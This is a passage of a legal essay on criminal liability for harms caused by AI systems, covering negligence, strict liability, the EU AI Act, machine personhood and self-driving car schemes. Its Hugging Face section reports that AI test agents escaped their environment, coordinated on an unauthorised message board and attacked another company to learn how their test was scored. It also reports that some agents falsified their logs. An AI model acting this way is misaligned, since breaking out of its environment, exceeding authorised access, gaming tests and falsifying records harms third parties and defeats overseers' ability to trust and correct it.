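The doctrine does not settle how much risk is acceptable, or who should decide. Kızılırmak notes that the risks of sport fall mostly on the players, while the risks of AI also fall on people who are not involved. Pedestrians, for example, have not agreed to take part in tests of self-driving cars. It is therefore not enough for a developer to show that total benefits exceed total harm, particularly if a cheap precaution would have protected the people who bear the risk.

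### Proposals for stricter liability

In *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law*, Vadim Khiluta, who teaches in Belarus, argues that courts should revise their traditional approach to negligence when they judge the creators, developers and users of AI. He believes the law already punishes people for their careless actions, not for the consequences. If so, a legislature could punish the release of a dangerously untested system before it hurts anyone. Prosecutors would then not have to connect a developer's mistake to a particular death years later, but legislators would still have to define "dangerously untested".

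Pang and Olkhovik, who work in China and Russia, propose "relatively strict liability" for today's AI, meaning strict liability within limits that legislation sets. They argue that finding out how an opaque system reached its decision may be uneconomic or even impossible, which makes guilt hard to prove. If a self-driving car causes an accident and its user took no part in the driving, they would exempt the user and hold the owner, manufacturer or programmer liable. A user who was partly in control and failed to brake would be jointly liable with those parties. The parties could reduce or escape liability by giving good reasons.

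In effect, this proposal makes defendants prove their innocence. Joint liability works for compensation because one party can pay and recover a share from the others, but nobody can serve part of a prison sentence for someone else. The proposal also conflicts with Russia's ban on criminal liability without guilt. Dremliuga himself says it would be unfair to hold an owner, commander or designer strictly liable for everything an AI system does.

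Krook's narrower proposal would apply strict liability to developers whose systems create systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to whole societies, economies or infrastructures. He compares these developers to chemical companies, which can be strictly liable for pollution that endangers public health. He hopes strict liability would make developers more vigilant, but concedes that they may already be trying and failing to prevent jailbreaks. In that case, it would punish some of them for something they did not know how to prevent, though it might also deter them from releasing the most dangerous systems.

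### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union's 2024 AI Act is the most important attempt since Dremliuga and Prisekina's article to write down what developers must do. It sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, provide instructions, make human oversight possible, and use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

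The Act does not explicitly cover criminal liability for harm a system causes. Kızılırmak argues that courts can still use its duties as a source of the duty of care, if those duties serve to reduce risk. Breaking the rule on representative data could therefore be evidence of negligence, but failing to keep logs generally could not, because logs help investigators after an accident and do not prevent it. As with other standards, a developer who complies with the Act has strong evidence of due care but no guarantee of acquittal.

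If the Act's high-risk rules cover the building-site robot, a prosecutor no longer has to rely on what competitors do. Test data that include no one lying down are hardly representative of a site where people fall. The court would still have to decide whether the omission was gross.

The Act does not fill the gap everywhere, because it excludes military systems and is not law in Russia or the United States. The technical standards meant to spell out its duties have also been slow to appear. Partly for this reason, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, has been available since 2023. It describes how organisations should set up a system for managing AI risks, but it does not specify acceptable error rates, such as how often a robot may fail to detect a person.

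The Act requires providers to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until what remains is "acceptable", but it does not define an acceptable failure rate either. If the robot had passed every required test and still missed one person in a million, a criminal court would have to decide whether the maker should have sold it.

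## Dividing liability among developers, operators and the machine

If the court decides that the maker should not have sold the robot, it still has to decide which people were guilty. One engineer may have chosen the training pictures, another may have run the tests, and a manager may have approved the release without reading the results. In his chapter for Kokuryo and colleagues, Dremliuga asks the world community to discuss new rules for prosecuting crimes committed with AI. The rules would take account of how guilty the commander, the developer, the machine-learning specialist and other responsible people each were. He proposes this at the end of his argument about intent, mainly with military robots in mind, and gives no formula for dividing the guilt.

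Criminal law may not need a formula for dividing liability. A civil court can make one defendant pay 70% of the compensation and another 30%, but one person's criminal guilt does not reduce another's. Suppose a specialist finds in testing that an army robot sometimes mistakes farmers for soldiers, and reports it. A manager deletes the finding from the manual to win a contract, and a commander who trusts the manual sends the robot out. It kills a farmer. A court can acquit the specialist and the commander and convict the manager, using the ordinary rules about what each knew and accepted. The manager would be no less guilty if the commander had seen the finding too.

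The proposal would be more useful in international law. The manager probably could not be convicted at the International Criminal Court if the death was likely but not virtually certain. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, someone who supplies the means for another person's crime must also act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a manager who only wants the contract has no such purpose. New rules could cover people who knowingly put others' lives at serious risk, but this would extend liability to recklessness, which requires no new concept of guilt.

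### The machine as a defendant

Dremliuga says he would have preferred to avoid the subject of AI as a legal person, but public interest was too great. He accepts that a state could make an AI system a defendant if it chose to, since legal systems have recognised idols and features of the natural environment as persons. He also mentions the humanoid robot Sophia. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted Sophia citizenship, although it is unclear what rights came with this. But he argues that convicting a machine would achieve nothing useful.

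Dremliuga and Prisekina argue mainly against Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal lawyer who believes AI systems can meet all the requirements of criminal liability. In his view, a robot arm that strikes a worker performs the outward act. For the guilty mind, he treats knowledge as taking in facts and processing them, and intent as having a goal and acting to reach it. He does not require feelings, since a person who kills without feeling anything is still a murderer. He also adapts the punishments, so that a prison sentence, for example, becomes a fixed period during which nobody may use the system.

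Dremliuga replies that punishment depends on human nature. The death penalty matters because people fear death, so a machine would have to learn to fear death before the penalty could punish it. Community service is a punishment because people dislike dull, unpaid work, so it would not punish a warehouse robot that already does such work every day.

Hallevy's best precedent is the company, which many countries convict of crimes even though it has no feelings either. Dremliuga answers that a company represents a group of people. A fine reduces its profits and share value, which gives its managers and employees a reason to obey the law. He doubts that punishing an AI system would affect anyone this way.

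The contrast is weaker than he suggests. If a model earns its owner $10 million a month and a court switches it off for a year, the owner loses $120 million. The court has then in effect fined the owner without proving that the owner did anything wrong. If there was proof, the prosecutor could have charged the owner directly. Switching off a dangerous system may still be a sensible way to protect people, but, like putting down a dangerous dog, it does not require a conviction.

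Dremliuga's other objection is that the real offenders could shift the blame onto the machine. He expects developers to take less care if the system can be blamed, and he fears that governments will build ever more independent weapons and then say that the weapons decided to commit genocide on their own. Hallevy answers this in theory by adding the machine's liability to that of its programmers and users rather than replacing theirs. Dremliuga is worried about practice, where a prosecutor short of time might settle for the easier defendant. As evidence, he notes that critics make the same complaint about companies. The comparison is suggestive, but no country has tried convicting AI systems.

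The best case for convicting a machine concerns harm for which no human is to blame. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examined such cases in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and Giannini and Kwik describe their idea of negligence failures as a possible development of this "irreducibility challenge". Abbott and Sarch think that a conviction could express society's condemnation and put pressure on developers, but they prefer more modest changes to the law that applies to people, together with civil liability. They discuss, as one option, naming a responsible person for each system. The police would then know whom to question, but under a rule like Russia's ban on liability without guilt, a court could punish that person only for failing in a duty, such as testing or monitoring the system.

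Dremliuga's refusal to put the machine on trial is in tension with his claim that it has its "own cognition and will". In English law, a free and informed decision by another adult usually breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who supplied heroin was not guilty of manslaughter when the buyer chose to inject it and died. If a robot had a will like the buyer's, its commander could argue that the robot's decision broke the chain, which is the excuse Dremliuga wants to deny commanders.

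A dog has some kind of will and is not a legal person, so the same could be true of an AI system. But Dremliuga also writes that current AI systems do not share significant traits with humans. That is easiest to reconcile with an AI system having a will if "will" means only that the machine directs its own movements. A will in that sense gives courts little reason to change their concept of guilt.

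### Who answers for a self-driving car

When there are no special rules, criminal liability can fall on the human operator, as it did after a death in Arizona. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. A prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

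Giannini and Kwik compare three attempts to allocate liability more deliberately. The French and British schemes cover self-driving vehicles, while the Singaporean proposal covers AI in general.

| | France | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2021 ordinance, in use since September 2022 | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
| Who is immune | the driver, while the system has control and the driver is using it as its conditions require | the "user-in-charge", for the way the car drives itself |
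| When immunity ends | when the driver takes over, or ignores a request to do so | when the user takes over, or the time allowed for doing so runs out |
| Who answers instead | the manufacturer, for causing death or injury through its own fault | the company that obtained authorisation for the car, mainly through fines and other regulatory penalties |

The British Act also requires a licensed operator for cars that travel without a user-in-charge. It creates offences for companies that withhold safety information from the regulator or provide false information, with heavier penalties in some cases of death or serious injury. Marketing an ordinary car as self-driving can also be a crime.

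These rules would change the case of the passenger who asked a self-driving car to hurry to the station. If the passenger was using the system properly, neither country would punish them for how the car drove. In France, a prosecutor could charge the manufacturer but would have to prove it was at fault for the car's tendency to pass close to pedestrians. In Britain, the regulator could fine the company or suspend the car's authorisation without proving that any particular person had a guilty mind. Prosecutors would look instead at what the company had told the regulator.

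I find the British approach more promising for companies because it is easier to establish whether a safety report was false than whether an engineer should have foreseen a particular manoeuvre. It also partly addresses Dremliuga's worry that a profitable developer will simply pay for the harm, since a company that loses its authorisation cannot keep selling the service.

But it leaves people inside the company largely out of reach if they were careless and reported everything truthfully.

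The Singaporean proposal comes from a law reform committee of the Singapore Academy of Law, which set out several options in 2021 without choosing one. One option would make it a crime to create, alter or use a program rashly or negligently in a way that endangers others. Another would require whoever controls the program to take reasonable steps to stop the harm once it appears. This duty suits systems that learn, because it applies even if nobody predicted the harm.

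Giannini and Kwik like the clear lines between liability and immunity, but only if people can do what the law requires. Ten seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h covers about 300 metres, gives a driver who has been reading little time to understand the situation and take over. They therefore want tests of whether drivers can regain control in time, and training and licences for users. They also criticise the schemes for neglecting biased data and for treating the producer as a single entity. Dremliuga's list is better on the second point because it separates the developer from the machine-learning specialist.

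The British scheme is not yet fully in force. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the Act in the second half of 2027, with pilots of self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

### The machine as evidence

In *Operational Agency* (2026), Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang propose that courts use an AI system's observable features, including its apparent cognition and will, as evidence about the people behind it, without treating the system as a person. The system's goals bear on what those people intended, its ability to predict consequences on what they could foresee, and its safeguards on how much care they took. A court would then trace the harm back to the developers, deployers and users.

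This could help when a company has kept few records. If the building-site robot has no working safeguard for people lying down, that is evidence about how its maker tested it. A system's goals are less reliable evidence, because it can learn to pursue something nobody wanted. A prosecutor would still have to show what a particular person knew, or should have known, about the system.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

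In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in what should have been an isolated environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the broadcaster KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers.

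METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They wanted to cheat, and seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

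Under Hallevy's theory, the agents seem guilty because they had a goal and registered the facts that made the attack wrong. But it is unclear whom a court would sentence. The 700 agents were separate runs of a few models, and many had ended by 12 July. OpenAI told METR that its researchers no longer had access to the main model involved. This loss of access is close to Hallevy's version of prison, but it doesn't establish whether anyone at OpenAI was to blame.

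Nothing in METR's findings suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. It is harder to tell whether anyone foresaw it. The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points to a May 2026 paper co-written by OpenAI staff. In its tests, an earlier model captured 210 "flags", pieces of data that prove a successful hack, but 90 did not count because the model had exploited a flaw other than the assigned one. OpenAI has also said that agents used unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that the agents shared.

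These events were warnings only to people who knew of them. A researcher who had read the paper could expect agents to stray from the assigned flaw, but might have believed that the test environment would contain them. An engineer who knew about the administrator access might not have known what the next test would ask the agents to do. Each would have foreseen only part of the danger. A manager who knew both facts and allowed the test without better isolation would be much closer to recklessness.

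The published evidence points more towards negligence, if anything. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says that the attack took company officials by surprise, and that OpenAI did not notice it until well after others had contained the threat. This makes it less likely that the officials consciously accepted the risk, but it does not excuse them if a careful company would have been watching.

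Even proof of recklessness might not be enough for a hacking conviction, because the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional, unauthorised access to a computer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the agents' conduct would probably have fallen within the Act if a human had done the same. It also thinks British law may lack an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm.

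Refusing to treat AI as a person can help a company avoid criminal liability. Under American federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If 700 employees had broken into Hugging Face to improve their test scores, prosecutors could have considered charging OpenAI on that basis. An AI agent is not an employee and cannot legally commit a crime, so there is no offence to attribute to the company. Dremliuga does not consider this when he warns that legal personhood for AI would let real offenders escape.

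Dremliuga's suggestion of treating the most dangerous AI systems like guns or explosives might fill the gap. The law punishes people for possessing explosives without permission, even if nothing explodes. He admits that enforcing such a rule for software could require surveillance of private computers, but this is less of a problem if the rule covers only a few large companies. A legislature could require them to prove that a test environment is secure before they run such a test, and punish any that go ahead without permission.

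The case also shows a weakness in using a machine's records as evidence. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified some entries, so that the records showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The examples it saw were small tests, and it could not rule out having missed others. A court that relies on a system's records may first have to establish that the system did not alter them.

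### Civil suits and criminal investigations

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The suit is civil, so nobody faces prison in this case. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones.

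According to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A company can know that its safeguards are weak and still not foresee an attack that was foreseeable. A criminal court would have to treat the two claims separately, because the first points towards recklessness and the second towards negligence.

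OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That argument may help OpenAI show that its precautions were no worse than its competitors', but it also suggests that the danger was well known in the industry. In an August legal alert, *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) noted that Anthropic had disclosed similar unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own tests.

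Florida has gone further and opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a different event, a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused gunman had used ChatGPT before the shooting. The state is relying on its law about people who aid, abet or counsel a crime, according to The Capitolist's *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooting* (2026). Florida courts generally require such a helper to have intended the crime, which will be difficult to prove if no employee knew about the gunman's plans. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI denies responsibility.

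The investigators are nevertheless looking at individuals as well as chat logs. The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, lists organisational charts of executives and department heads among the records demanded. Florida also filed a civil suit in June 2026, but no criminal charges against OpenAI appear to have followed so far.

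In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the developer and the operator of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. The developer was sentenced to four years in prison and the operator to 18 months. According to Cao's *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (2026), the app used a foreign company's model. The model generated the obscene replies, but OECD's *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026) says that the defendants had intentionally modified its prompts to produce such content. The court could therefore find intent in the instructions they gave.

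Their appeal may test how closely a court must connect those instructions to the model's output. Zhang (2026) reported in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that the appeal court adjourned the case in January 2026 to wait for expert opinions on technical issues. The appeal was still pending in April.
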